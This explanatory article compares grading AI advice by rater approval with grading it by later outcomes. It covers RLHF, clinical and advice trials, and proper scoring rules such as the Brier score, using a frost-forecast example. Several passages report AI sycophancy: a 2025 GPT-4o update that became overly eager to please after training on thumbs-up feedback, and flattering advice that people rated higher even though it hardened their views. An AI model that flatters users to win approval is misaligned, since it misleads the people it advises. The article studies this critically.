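# Scoring AI recommendations against later outcomes rather than rater approval

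## What does it mean to grade advice by what happened?

Outcome grading means judging advice by comparing it with what later happened. Weather services do this when they measure how far a recorded forecast was from the actual weather, a practice they call forecast verification. Most advice from AI systems is graded by rater approval instead. A user, an expert or a second AI model reads the advice and judges it before anyone knows the consequences. Developers use these judgments to compare and train language models, so the raters' tastes shape the advice.

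Suppose a fruit grower asks an AI system at six in the evening whether to protect the trees from frost overnight. Someone grading the answer at that point has only its text to judge. By sunrise, they can check how cold it got, which settles much of the question.

### How raters grade an answer on the spot

The simplest method of collecting ratings is a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button under the answer. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on training with human ratings, lists these buttons among the most common ways to collect feedback on models in public use. Some developers ask for a score from 1 to 5 instead. For training, the usual format is the pairwise preference, in which the rater sees two answers to the same question and picks the better one. Arena, a public website where visitors compare anonymous models, uses this format and also allows a tie.

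Comparisons are popular because telling a good answer from a bad one is much easier than writing a good one. But as Lambert points out, the chosen answer only has to beat the alternative on the screen, and both may be wrong. This matters for advice because if two systems tell the grower that tonight is safe, the one that says so more clearly wins the comparison even if the orchard freezes.

Experts can grade more carefully with a rubric. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) defines a rubric as a structured set of explicit criteria for assessing a model's output. The finest-grained rubrics consist of yes-or-no items. Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues (2025) built a large collection of such rubrics for professional advice in *PRBench*. They recruited 182 legal and financial professionals, who wrote 1,100 tasks based on their own work and their clients'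 questions, and 19,356 criteria for grading the answers. Each criterion carries a weight between −10 and +10. One criterion deducts points from an answer for discussing a section of the US tax code that is irrelevant to the question.

The rules for writing these criteria require each one to contain all the information a grader needs to apply it. This makes grading quick and repeatable, but it also means that later outcomes, such as whether the client won the case or lost the money, cannot affect the score.

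A model can also do the rating, and its low price is a large part of the appeal. Lambert estimates that, as of 2026, a single human preference costs about $1 or more, while one from a leading AI model costs less than a cent. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) treats written criteria as the main difference between grading by rubric and plain model judging, which often relies on criteria that nobody has written down. PRBench combines the two by having a model apply the experts' criteria. To choose the judge, Akyürek and colleagues had models and pairs of experts grade the same answers on 101 tasks. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, on which 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The two best model judges scored about 0.60 against the experts, close to the 0.59 that the experts scored against each other.

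So a good model judge can stand in for an expert about as well as another expert can, at least on this material. But kappa here measures agreement between readers of the same text, and two readers can agree that an answer is excellent yet both be wrong about what will happen when someone acts on it. Model judges also have failings, such as a preference for their own answers. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human ratings have more noise and less bias than AI ratings.

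### How ratings become a training signal

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the standard way to train a model on human preferences. Developers start with a language model that already follows instructions and have raters compare its answers. They use these comparisons to train a second model, called a reward model, which takes a question and an answer and returns a number that is higher for the kinds of answers raters prefer. Then they adjust the language model so that its answers score higher.

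Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey written for statisticians, set out the mathematics. Write *x* for the question, *y*₁ and *y*₂ for two answers, and *r* for the reward. The usual assumption is that the probability of a rater preferring the first answer depends only on the difference between the two rewards:

P(*y*₁ preferred to *y*₂) = σ(*r*(*x*, *y*₁) − *r*(*x*, *y*₂)), where σ(*z*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*z*)).

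If two answers have equal rewards, each has a 50% chance of being preferred. A difference of 1 gives the higher-reward answer a 73% chance, and a difference of 2 gives it 88%. Training the reward model means finding the function *r* that makes the recorded choices most probable. Adding 10 to every reward would leave these probabilities unchanged, so comparisons can measure how much better one answer is than another, but not whether either is good in absolute terms.

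In the last step, developers adjust the language model to maximise the average of

*r*(*x*, *y*) − τ × (drift from the starting model).

The drift term is a Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the new model's distribution of answers has moved from the old one's, and τ sets how strongly this drift is penalized. Without this penalty, the language model could exploit flaws in the reward model to get high rewards for answers that are no better.

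Liu and colleagues use a real comparison as a running example. Someone asked two models for the name of the South African president. One answered Jacob Zuma. The other answered Cyril Ramaphosa and suggested checking a recent source, and the rater preferred that answer. A rater can look up a president's name, but can't check the answers to the grower's question until morning. The rater's choice on that question therefore records an impression of the two answers, perhaps a well-informed one. The mathematics is the same in both cases, and neither formula contains a term for the overnight temperature.

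Developers rarely train models on approval alone. For mathematics and programming, they can often reward answers that pass an automatic check. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the answer among the things the company considers when choosing rewards. It also describes an April 2025 update to GPT-4o that added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI began withdrawing the update within days because the model had become noticeably more eager to please, and wrote in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

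### What an outcome grade needs

To grade advice by its outcome, somebody has to record the advice as the user received it, along with a date for checking the result, a rule for deciding what the result was, and something to compare the advice with.

"It may get cold this week" can't be graded because it gives no numerical probability, place or temperature threshold. A gradable version would be "There is a 30% chance that the thermometer in the lower orchard reads 0°C or less between sunset tonight and sunrise tomorrow." The place matters as much as the threshold, since the nearest airport might stay above freezing when the lower orchard does not. Even a good rule for settling the forecast relies on imperfect measurements. According to the forecast verification guide from CAWCR, an Australian weather and climate research centre, forecasters mostly ignore errors in the observations, and can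 safely do so when those errors are much smaller than the errors in the forecasts.

Grading advice by outcomes also requires a comparison, though this need is less obvious. Brooks and Doswell (1996), in *A Comparison of Measures-Oriented and Distributions-Oriented Approaches to Forecast Verification*, checked 590 forecasts of the day's high temperature in Oklahoma City. The local National Weather Service office was wrong by 2.8°F on average, which alone gives little idea of how good the forecasters were. Repeating the previous day's high would have been wrong by 6.6°F, so the office removed 58% of that error. However, averaging two computer-generated forecasts would have been wrong by only 3.0°F, and the office improved on that by just 8%. An AI adviser's grade will depend on the choice of comparison in the same way.

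So far the advice has been a forecast, a claim about what will happen. If the forecast is "There is a 30% chance of frost tonight", the grower will know by sunrise whether frost came, although a single night can't show whether 30% was the right number. "Protect the trees tonight" is a recommendation, which never becomes true or false. If the grower follows it and no frost comes, the money is gone, but protecting the trees may still have been sensible given what anyone knew that evening.

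A recommendation combines a probability with a view of what is at stake. *Decisions, decisions…!* (Palmer and Richardson, 2014), a short article on the use of weather forecasts, mentions a commuter deciding whether to carry an umbrella and a governor deciding whether to evacuate a coastal city ahead of a possible hurricane. The same 30% chance of bad weather could reasonably lead them to very different decisions, because evacuating a city needlessly is far worse than carrying an umbrella needlessly, and failing to evacuate before a hurricane is far worse than getting a coat wet. Grading a recommendation therefore requires knowing what the user stood to lose from each choice, and having some idea of what would have happened under the other one.

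### Three senses of a good forecast

*What is a good forecast?* (Murphy, 1993) distinguishes three senses in which a forecast can be good, and many meteorologists now use this distinction. Consistency is the match between the forecast and what the forecaster believes. Quality is the match between forecasts and observations. Value is the benefit users get from making decisions with the forecasts.

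A forecast's quality can differ from its value. The CAWCR guide gives the example of predicting clear skies over the Sahara in the dry season, which is accurate but almost useless. It also describes a computer model that correctly predicts scattered thunderstorms in a region but puts them in the wrong spots. This prediction would do very poorly on most standard scores, but it could greatly help someone preparing the public forecast.

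*The Value of AI Advice* (Wolczynski, Saar-Tsechansky and Wang, 2024) defines an adviser's value as the improvement over what the human expert would have achieved alone, after accounting for the time spent dealing with the advice. Advice can improve a decision only when it contradicts the expert's own judgment, and resolving a contradiction takes time. A less accurate adviser can therefore be better for a particular expert if it is strong where that expert is weak.

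A rater cannot see consistency, which is whether the advice matches the adviser's best estimate. If an adviser's best estimate is 30% but it says 10% to be reassuring, the grower sees the same number that an honest adviser with an estimate of 10% would give. Brooks and Doswell said nothing about consistency because they had no access to the forecasters' private judgments. Outcomes don't show what a forecaster believed either, but some scoring methods make honesty the forecaster's best strategy. This matters because a loss of consistency directly affects both quality and value, as Murphy showed by example.

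A rater also cannot judge the answer's quality that evening, because the observation it must be compared with does not exist yet. A knowledgeable rater can still usefully catch a misread weather map or a wrong date. Raters do better with value. The grower knows whether the answer arrived in time, was clear and addressed the decision at hand. Advice that fails on these points will probably help nobody, however accurate it is, so a rating can detect some of the conditions for value. Whether the advice actually helps depends on the frost and on what the grower decides to do.

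### Two advisers and a hundred nights

An invented example makes it possible to follow the methods of outcome grading with the same numbers throughout. Two AI advisers serve one orchard for 100 nights, and frost comes on 20 of them. Each evening both advisers give the grower a probability of frost. The nights fall into three groups:

| Nights | Adviser A's forecast | Adviser B's forecast | Nights with frost |
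| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 60 | 5% | 0% | 3 |
| 30 | 30% | 10% | 9 |
| 10 | 80% | 100% | 8 |

Protecting the trees costs $250 a night, and a frost on an unprotected night costs $1,000. For simplicity, this example assumes that protection always prevents the whole loss.

The last column is empty when the grower reads the forecasts. Which adviser would get the higher rating on the evening itself?

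Many growers would probably rate B higher. On 70 of the 100 evenings B's forecast is a flat 0% or 100%, so the grower has nothing to puzzle over. A is never certain. Its 5% on a quiet evening can look like hedging, and its 30% on the 30 middling nights is more worrying than B's 10% without settling what to do. A more suspicious grower, who may well remember a night when frost came after someone promised it wouldn't, might mark B down for claiming certainty about the weather at all.

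## Do people's ratings of advice agree with how it turns out?

The grower might prefer B in the evening and change their mind by the end of the season. The orchard is an invented example, so it can't show how often that happens with real advice. Several recent studies can help, because researchers recorded what people thought at the time and then waited for the results.

Most of these studies tested GPT-4, GPT-4o or Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which OpenAI and Anthropic released in 2023 and 2024. Much stronger models have since appeared, so the studies are a poor guide to how good AI advice is today. They are still evidence about whether an early rating predicts a later result.

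### Better records, but no clear change in patients

Penda Health runs primary care clinics in and around Nairobi. Patients there mostly see clinical officers, who study for three years and then treat everything from fevers to high blood pressure. At the end of January 2025, Penda gave about half of its clinicians a tool called AI Consult, which used GPT-4o to check each patient's record as the clinician filled it in. The tool showed a green, yellow or red light. A red light meant a possible danger to the patient. The clinician had to acknowledge the warning before going on, but could still ignore the advice.

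*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness et al., 2025) compared 39,849 visits with and without AI Consult, an AI tool for clinicians. OpenAI funded the study and took part in the analysis. The researchers had 108 doctors grade the records of 5,666 visits without telling them that some of the clinicians had an AI tool. The doctors scored history-taking, tests, diagnosis and treatment from 1 to 5, and a 1 or 2 counted as a clinically meaningful error. In the main part of the study, visits with AI Consult had 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. All 36 AI Consult users who answered a survey said that it had improved the care they gave.

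These doctors graded records without seeing any patients. Clinicians with the tool wrote longer notes, about 600 characters against 490 by the end of the study, and a fuller note can make the same care look better. The measured improvement was larger when language models applied the same grading form. The reduction in treatment errors was 21.5% when GPT-4.1 did the grading, compared with 12.7% when the doctors did. Korom and colleagues suggest this may be because a language model had already checked the notes, so clinicians were in effect writing for a similar grader.

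The doctors also disagreed a good deal about which records contained an error, with kappas (a measure of agreement beyond chance) from 0.22 to 0.29. However, random disagreement would tend to shrink a difference between the two groups of visits, and is unlikely to have created one.

Penda also phoned patients eight days after their visits. Of those whose clinician had the tool, 3.8% said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others. This difference could easily be due to chance, and about six in ten patients did not answer.

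*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (2026), by Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, reports a later trial in the same network, with patient outcomes as its main measure. The researchers randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without AI Consult, which still used GPT-4o, and enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. Six Kenyan family doctors graded the records of 2,000 visits and again preferred those from the AI group. With the tool, the adjusted odds of being graded appropriate were 74% higher for diagnoses and 71% higher for treatment plans. Patients' median satisfaction on the day of the visit was 4 out of 5 in both groups, which makes sense because they never saw the tool.

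The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, defined as returning with unresolved symptoms, needing unplanned care at a higher level, or having a safety problem such as a missed diagnosis or death. Research assistants who didn't know which group a patient was in phoned on days 3 and 14, and the family doctors decided which events counted. This outcome therefore also involved human judgment, but the doctors judged after learning what had happened to the patient.

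Treatment failed slightly more often with the AI tool (102 of 4,693 patients, 2.2%) than without it (94 of 4,654, 2.0%). But after adjustment for clinic and clinician, the odds ratio was 0.77, which for events this rare means roughly 23% fewer failures with the tool. The 95% confidence interval (0.55 to 1.08) included 1, which would mean no difference, so the trial did not establish a benefit.

### Why the raw and adjusted figures disagree

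Random assignment makes two groups similar on average, but this trial assigned 103 clinicians rather than thousands of individual patients. Clinicians work mostly at particular clinics, so the two groups ended up with very different mixes of clinics. The Zimmerman clinic supplied 23% of the patients in the AI group and 9% of those in the other group, while the Pipeline clinic supplied 2% and 13%.

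If patients at some clinics are sicker, or more likely to come back, this imbalance can reverse a comparison. An invented example with two clinics shows how:

| Clinic | Failures without the tool | Failures with the tool |
| --- | --- | --- |
| High-risk clinic | 40 of 1,000 (4.0%) | 96 of 3,000 (3.2%) |
| Low-risk clinic | 30 of 3,000 (1.0%) | 8 of 1,000 (0.8%) |
| Both together | 70 of 4,000 (1.75%) | 104 of 4,000 (2.6%) |

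The tool cuts failures by a fifth at each clinic. It still looks worse overall, because most of its patients came from the clinic where treatment fails more often. Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox. Statistical adjustment corrects for it by estimating how the tool changes the odds of failure from each clinic's own underlying rate.

Agweyu and colleagues adjusted for differences between clinics and between individual clinicians in this way. The uneven mix probably explains the discrepancy, but their article gives no failure counts by clinic to confirm it. In a related analysis, the estimates favoured the tool at 14 of the 16 clinics. The statistical model pulls each clinic's estimate towards the average for all of them, so this agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. The adjusted figure is still the better guide because the raw one partly reflects where the patients lived.

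### When a rating is really a forecast

Reviewers of a research proposal have to guess whether the idea will work, and *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025) tested how good those guesses are. The ideas were new ways of prompting language models, some written by human experts and the rest by an AI agent based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In an earlier study, expert reviewers had scored them from 1 to 10. For the new study, 43 researchers each carried out one randomly assigned idea, spending an average of 103 hours on it, and wrote a short paper on the results. A new group of 58 reviewers graded the papers without knowing where the ideas had come from.

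Before the experiments, reviewers expected the AI ideas to be more effective, giving them 6.00 on average against 4.83 for the human ideas. After seeing the results, reviewers gave the AI ideas 4.13 and the human ideas 4.78. This reversal could be due to chance, because the difference between the later scores is not statistically significant when each idea counts once. There is much stronger evidence that the AI ideas' scores fell further. They fell by 1.88 points, compared with 0.05 for the human ideas, and chance alone would rarely produce a difference that large.

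The second grade is also a human rating rather than an objective measurement. This makes it easier to see how knowing the results affected the ratings, because the reviewers came from similar backgrounds and used similar forms both times. The main difference was that the second group could see what had happened.

The early reviewers' comments help explain their mistakes. Many assumed that the method would work. One thought an AI idea would make a solid paper "assuming the experiments are successful and thorough". Reviewers also gave credit for plans that proved impractical. One AI idea relied partly on a dataset that did not exist. Six others called for evaluations by people, which the researchers replaced with automatic ones to save time and money. These changes explain little of the fall, because leaving out those six ideas did not change the conclusions.

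The early scores were also of little use for choosing among ideas from the same source. The correlation between expected and observed effectiveness was 0.17 for the AI ideas and 0.02 for the human ones, where 1 would be a perfect match. With about twenty ideas in each group and reviewers who often disagree, even a useful early score might show a weak correlation. The study also covered only one kind of research. People spent an average of 94 hours carrying out each AI idea and 113 hours on each human one, which might have hurt the AI ideas' results a little, although reviewers judged both sets of projects about equally faithful to the original ideas.

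Raters of personal advice face a similar problem. For *When AI Gives Advice*, Kumar, Chahal and colleagues (2026) took 50 requests for help from a Reddit forum on self-discipline. They asked 161 people who gave advice in their jobs, such as teachers, fitness coaches and counsellors, to compare answers from GPT-4o and GPT-5 with the top-voted comment on each request and another popular one. The raters didn't know who or what had written each answer. They rated both models above the human comments for effectiveness, clarity, support and fit to the person's situation. The models' lead grew when the raters were asked to imagine the person following each piece of advice for several months and to rank the answers by long-term benefit.

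Nobody checked whether the people on Reddit became more disciplined, so that ranking is an untested forecast. *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial by the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, that did follow people up. In the trial, 2,302 people in the UK talked to GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Most discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships, while a control group discussed hobbies and interests. Two to three weeks later, about 75% of those who had discussed a problem said they had followed the AI's advice.

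Their well-being did not improve more than the control group's. Right after the conversation it was slightly lower, by 0.09 on a score combining several questionnaires about mood, health and satisfaction. By the follow-up the difference was 0.02, with a 95% interval from 0.07 lower to 0.04 higher. People who followed the advice reported larger gains than people who didn't, but so did those who followed advice about their hobbies. Perhaps people who are ready to make changes are more likely to take advice and more likely to feel better.

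The professionals in the Reddit study could still be right about GPT-4o, because it might give better advice than a Reddit commenter even if neither makes people happier. The trial also had no group that went without AI. Even the hobby conversations contained advice, which about 60% of that group said they had followed. So the trial can't show the effect of GPT-4o's advice compared with no conversation, and it didn't test whether a friend or a counsellor would have done better.

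Cheng and colleagues (*Science*, 2026) found a more direct conflict in experiments on flattering advice. People discussing a personal dispute rated a flattering AI's answers more highly than a less flattering one's, but the flattering answers also left them more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. The researchers measured these attitudes soon after people read the advice and did not follow the disputes to their end. The results are therefore a reason to expect worse outcomes from flattering advice, but they do not show that those outcomes occurred.

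### What people do with the advice

Good advice can fail if people ignore it or follow the wrong parts. For *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, Otis and colleagues gave a GPT-4 assistant to randomly chosen small-business owners in Kenya. They found no clear average effect on revenues or profits. But owners whose businesses had been doing badly did nearly 10% worse with the assistant, while those whose businesses had been doing well may have gained more than 15%.

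Owners of stronger and weaker businesses seemed to ask similar questions and receive similar advice. Their results appeared to differ because they chose to act on different advice. Someone grading the conversations would therefore have had little reason to rate one group's advice higher. Averaging profits across all the owners would also have hidden the difference, so the researchers found it only by comparing the two groups.

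The Nairobi trial has a similar gap between advice and action. The family doctors reviewed 1,000 of AI Consult's red warnings and considered 918 of them mostly or definitely safe and appropriate. Across all 1,000 cases, clinicians followed the advice fully in 195, partly in 573 and not at all in 232. The reviewers thought the clinician's decision was justified in only 284 cases. If they were right, many patients in the AI group missed some of the benefit of good advice. The 14-day outcome measures the effect of giving clinicians the tool, and the effect of following its advice could be larger.

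Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Directional AI Advice*, studied 11,666 visits to a large public hospital in Sichuan, China. They randomly offered about half of the patients a medical chatbot to consult before seeing a doctor, so its advice passed through both the patient and the doctor. A startup had adapted the chatbot from a general-purpose language model. Only 17% of the patients who were offered it used it. The chatbot usually attached warnings when it discussed medicines, but it recommended diagnostic tests almost without reservation.

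Doctors' decisions shifted in the same direction. The share of visits ending in a prescription fell 4.6 percentage points from about 87%, and the share with a diagnostic test rose 2.7 points from about 23%. Patients with access to the chatbot said they were less satisfied with the visit and less inclined to follow the doctor's instructions. But they were 1.2 points less likely to return to the hospital within two weeks, a result at the edge of statistical significance.

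So satisfaction fell without any sign of worse short-term outcomes, but this is weak evidence against ratings. Only 13% of patients answered the survey, and those offered the chatbot were less likely to respond. Respondents were also rating the whole visit rather than the AI's advice. A patient who expects medicine and leaves with an order for a blood test may be annoyed even if the test is a good idea. The doctors, however, found that patients who had used AI described their symptoms more clearly and were easier to talk to, though less inclined to do as they were told.

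### Did the ratings mislead, or did the outcomes miss a real gain?

Raters in these studies may reward advice that looks good but does little. Alternatively, the advice may have helped, but the researchers measured outcomes too early, or chose outcomes that were too rare or too coarse to show it.

If the doctors in the 2025 study were right about treatment errors, and treatment failures fall by the same proportion, 13%, the Nairobi trial should have found an odds ratio of about 0.87, or two to three fewer failures per 1,000 patients. Its interval, from 0.55 to 1.08, easily includes that benefit, but it also includes no benefit. The researchers chose the number of patients to detect a halving of the failure rate, from 2% to 1%. A later simulation suggested that detecting a modest effect on deaths and hospital admissions would take more than 100,000 patients.

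The 2025 Nairobi study's error rates imply that doctors saw a treatment error in more than half of visits without the tool. Yet about 96% of the patients who answered the phone said they felt better eight days later. Many of the errors may have been harmless. Some illnesses clear up despite the wrong treatment, and some mistakes take years to do damage. For example, a missed case of high blood pressure is unlikely to cause a stroke within 14 days. Neither study can separate these explanations, so the raters' preference for the AI group may reflect a large benefit to patients, a small one or none.

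In the UK trial of personal advice, rare outcomes are an unlikely explanation for the lack of a measured benefit, because every participant had a well-being score and the interval around the difference was narrow. The well-being score was more plausibly too blunt a measure. Someone who asks GPT-4o how to handle a difficult manager might handle the next meeting better without becoming measurably happier in life as a whole. Asking later whether the original problem had improved would have tested the advice more fairly. However, the researchers did ask people whether the advice they followed had made them feel better, and the answers were no more favourable for personal problems than for hobbies. This makes it less likely that the well-being score missed a large benefit.

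The research ideas are the hardest case for defenders of early ratings to explain. Every completed project produced a result that bore directly on what the reviewers were trying to predict, so effects too rare or too slow to appear can't explain why scores fell so much further for the AI ideas than for the human ones. The early reviewers seem to have been too generous to the AI ideas.

Outcomes can also mislead. Korom and colleagues looked at how often Penda's patients sought care elsewhere after a visit, a plausible sign that treatment had failed. When a doctor judged that the clinician had prescribed inappropriate medicines, 7.9% of patients went elsewhere, compared with 12.3% when all the medicines were appropriate. Grading clinicians on this outcome would therefore have rewarded bad prescribing. The researchers' explanation is that patients go elsewhere when they feel they haven't received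 the medicine they need, even if they don't need it.

An outcome like this partly measures approval. The drop in return visits at the Chinese hospital has the same weakness. It could mean that the chatbot's users got better care, or that they trusted the hospital less and stayed away. Chen and colleagues do not treat the drop as proof of better health.

These studies give most reason to distrust ratings that are predictions, such as whether an untested idea will work or whether advice will help over several months. Raters should do better with faults that are visible in the text, such as an unsafe prescription. This is plausible but largely untested here, because none of the studies showed that the errors doctors marked later harmed patients.

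### The case for judging advice on the spot

An immediate judgment can stop bad advice before anyone acts on it, whereas outcome grading can only measure the harm afterwards. In the UK trial, Luettgau and colleagues asked clinicians, career coaches and relationship counsellors to grade examples of safe and harmful advice. They trained a small language model on these grades and used it to check each of GPT-4o's messages before the participant saw it. When the checker flagged a message, GPT-4o wrote a new one. The researchers estimate that 22 of the 2,302 participants would otherwise have seen at least one potentially harmful message. But a checker trained on ratings will also repeat the raters' mistakes.

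Ratings are also much cheaper. Si and colleagues paid $50 for each review, while having a research idea carried out cost them about $2,660 for a project of average length ($20 an hour plus a $600 bonus), before computing costs. A developer comparing thousands of answers can't run an experiment on every one, and often can't wait months to learn which version of a model to release. Even imperfect ratings can help narrow down which ideas to test.

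People who read advice can see the reasons behind it, which the outcome alone may not reveal. During the 2025 study at Penda, an infant with vomiting, fever and low oxygen died after a visit in the AI group. In a simple tally of outcomes, that death counts against AI Consult. But the record shows that the tool had issued several red alerts recommending that the clinician reassess the child's breathing and give oxygen. The visit took place early in the rollout, when the software did not display such alerts reliably, and it is unclear whether the clinician saw them. A young adult with chest pain died in the other group, where AI Consult ran in the background without showing clinicians its advice. It had flagged the need for a closer check of the heart and lungs.

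The people reviewing these deaths already knew how the visits had ended, so their judgments were not strictly rater approval. But the alerts were available on the day, and a competent doctor could have recognised good advice in them without waiting to see whether the patient survived. Patients also sometimes recover despite dangerous suggestions. When there are only a few cases, reviewers can learn much more from reading the advice than from counting recoveries.

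Outcome data can also miss rare dangers. Agweyu and colleagues attributed none of the 33 deaths and hospital admissions in their trial to AI Consult. But the family doctors who read its 1,000 red warnings judged 42 to be at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate. Most of those 42 may have done no harm, perhaps because a clinician ignored them or the patient was lucky. A developer would still want to fix them before the tool reached millions of patients, but could not have found them from the outcome data.

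Patients have good reason to want a clear explanation and respectful treatment even if neither speeds their recovery. If access to a chatbot leaves people less satisfied with their doctor, that is a drawback regardless of how the number of return visits changes. The person who had the conversation can best judge whether it was respectful, and the natural way to find out is to ask them soon afterwards.

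Some harms also fall on people whom no follow-up will reach. If a clinician prescribes antibiotics for a cold, the patient will almost certainly recover anyway, and may tell the follow-up caller two weeks later that the treatment worked. But the unnecessary drugs make resistant bacteria slightly more likely to spread, and the person eventually harmed may live in another city. Neither the patient's rating nor the 14-day outcome would capture this harm, but a doctor reading the prescription could object to it the same day.

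## How can a score reward an honest probability?

A grader needs a rule for scoring an adviser's stated probability against the outcome. The simplest is the absolute error, the distance between the probability and the outcome, counting frost as 1 and no frost as 0. An adviser that gives a 70% chance of frost has an error of 0.3 if frost comes and 0.7 if it doesn't.

Scoring by absolute error rewards exaggeration. Suppose the adviser estimates a 70% chance of frost. If it reports 70%, its expected error is 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.42. If it reports 100%, it will have no error 70% of the time and an error of 1 the other 30%, for an expected error of 0.30, which is lower than any other answer would give. In general, the adviser gets the best expected score by reporting 100% whenever its estimate is above 50%, and 0% whenever it is below.

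Average error also ranks the wrong orchard adviser first. Frost came on 5%, 30% and 80% of the nights in the three groups, exactly as often as A had said. Yet A's average error is 0.215 and B's is 0.152, so B scores better even though frost came on three nights when B had given it no chance.

Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, showed how badly a score that doesn't reward honest probabilities can mislead people who are tuning real forecasts. They took 16,015 two-day-ahead forecasts of air pressure over the Pacific Northwest, each made from five runs of a weather model. The runs agreed too closely, with a typical spread of only 2.13 millibars against a typical error of 3.30. They multiplied the spread by different factors to see which gave the best score. Four scores that reward honest probabilities were best at factors between 1.6 and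 2.4. Another score, which is closely related to absolute error and counts the probability placed on the observed value, was best at a factor of 0.05, which would have made the already overconfident forecasts twenty times narrower.

### Proper scoring rules

A scoring rule is proper if a forecaster gets the best expected score by stating the probability it believes. It is strictly proper if every other answer has a worse expected score. Counting how often a forecast falls on the right side of 50% is proper but not strictly proper, because a forecaster that believes the probability is 70% has the same expected score whether it says 51%, 70% or 99%.

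To put this in symbols, write *p* for the probability the forecaster believes and *q* for the one it states. Let *S*(*q*, 1) be the penalty if the event happens and *S*(*q*, 0) the penalty if it doesn't. The rule is strictly proper if, for every *p*, the expected penalty

*p* *S*(*q*, 1) + (1 − *p*) *S*(*q*, 0)

is smallest at *q* = *p* and nowhere else.

The Brier score is the mean squared difference between stated probabilities and outcomes coded 0 or 1. For a single forecast, the expected penalty is

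*p*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*².

Differentiating with respect to *q* gives

−2*p*(1 − *q*) + 2(1 − *p*)*q* = 2(*q* − *p*).

This is negative when *q* is below *p* and positive when *q* is above it. The expected penalty therefore falls until *q* reaches *p* and rises afterwards, so only an honest report minimizes it.

The expected penalty also equals *p*(1 − *p*) + (*q* − *p*)². The first term is the penalty an honest forecaster expects because the outcome is uncertain, and the second is the penalty added by misstating the belief. An adviser that believes the probability is 70% has an expected penalty of 0.21 if it reports 70%, and reporting 100% adds 0.3² = 0.09.

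The logarithmic score is −ln of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened. The derivative of its expected penalty is (*q* − *p*) / (*q*(1 − *q*)), which also changes sign at *q* = *p*, so this score is strictly proper too.

Bröcker and Smith (2006) argue in *Scoring Probabilistic Forecasts* that properness matters even when there is no forecaster who needs an incentive to be honest. Their argument applies to AI systems, which might have no beliefs and no interest in their scores. If frost comes on 70% of a certain kind of night, an improper score can rank a system that says 100% above one that says 70%, so even a grader who only wants to find the better forecasts needs a proper score.

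### Scoring the orchard advisers

On the 60 quiet nights, A said 5%. Its penalty was 0.05² = 0.0025 on each of the 57 nights without frost and 0.95² = 0.9025 on each of the three with it, or 2.85 in total. B said 0%, so it paid nothing on 57 nights and 1 on each of the other three. The same arithmetic for the other groups gives:

| Nights | A's total Brier penalty | B's total Brier penalty |
| --- | --- | --- |
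| 60 | 2.85 | 3.00 |
| 30 | 6.30 | 7.50 |
| 10 | 1.60 | 2.00 |
| Average per night | 0.1075 | 0.125 |

A does better in every group, though not by much. But under the logarithmic score, A averages 0.35, while B's score is infinitely bad because frost came on three nights when B had called it impossible and did not come on two nights when B had called it certain.

The infinite penalty may be too harsh. If B had given 1% and 99% instead of 0% and 100%, its logarithmic score would have fallen from infinity to 0.47, while its Brier score would have moved only from 0.125 to 0.124. Perhaps B's 0% was 0.4% rounded down, in which case the infinite penalty mostly punishes rounding. But if 0% was B's actual estimate, a grower who believed it would have had no reason to take even the cheapest precaution against frost.

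The choice of rule can also change which adviser scores better. An adviser that said 20% every night would have a Brier score of 0.16, which is worse than B's, but a logarithmic score of 0.50, which is better than B's infinite score. All proper rules rank a perfect forecaster first, but Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in their review *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, point out that they can rank imperfect forecasters differently even with unlimited data. In *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) found that training with five different proper rules produced models with different kinds of error.

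The choice of score can depend on who will use the forecasts, since some people act on a 1% risk and others only on a 60% risk. Gneiting and Raftery describe a result that treats a proper score as a weighted sum over all these thresholds for action. The Brier score gives every threshold equal weight. The logarithmic score weights a threshold *t* by 1 / (*t*(1 − *t*)), which is 4 at 50% and about 101 at 1%, so it suits advice about rare disasters, where the difference between 1% and 0.01% may decide what people do. The Brier score is the safer choice for advisers that round to whole percentages. The grader should choose the score before seeing the results, since otherwise it is easy to pick the one that favours a preferred adviser.

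### From the Weather Bureau to a general theory

The Brier score began as an attempt to stop forecasters from gaming their grades. In *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, Brier (1950) complained that forecasters at the US Weather Bureau could find it easier to work out what would score well than to predict the weather. He wrote that, under his score, a forecaster would be "fooling nobody but himself" by giving only probabilities of zero and one without the skill to justify them.

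Brier added up the squared errors for rain and for no rain, so his scale runs from 0 to 2, twice the range in common use today. In his example, rain fell on three of ten occasions. The ten forecasts scored 0.19, while saying 30% every time would have scored 0.42. When colleagues tried the method on six-hour rain forecasts, some objected. Brier thought most of them had misunderstood it or were disappointed to learn how rarely they could be confident about rain.

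The statistician I. J. Good proposed the logarithmic score in 1952 and, as Bröcker and Smith recount, suggested that the UK Met Office's funding should depend on it. Waghmare and Ziegel credit the first clear statement of properness to a 1956 paper by the computer scientist John McCarthy.

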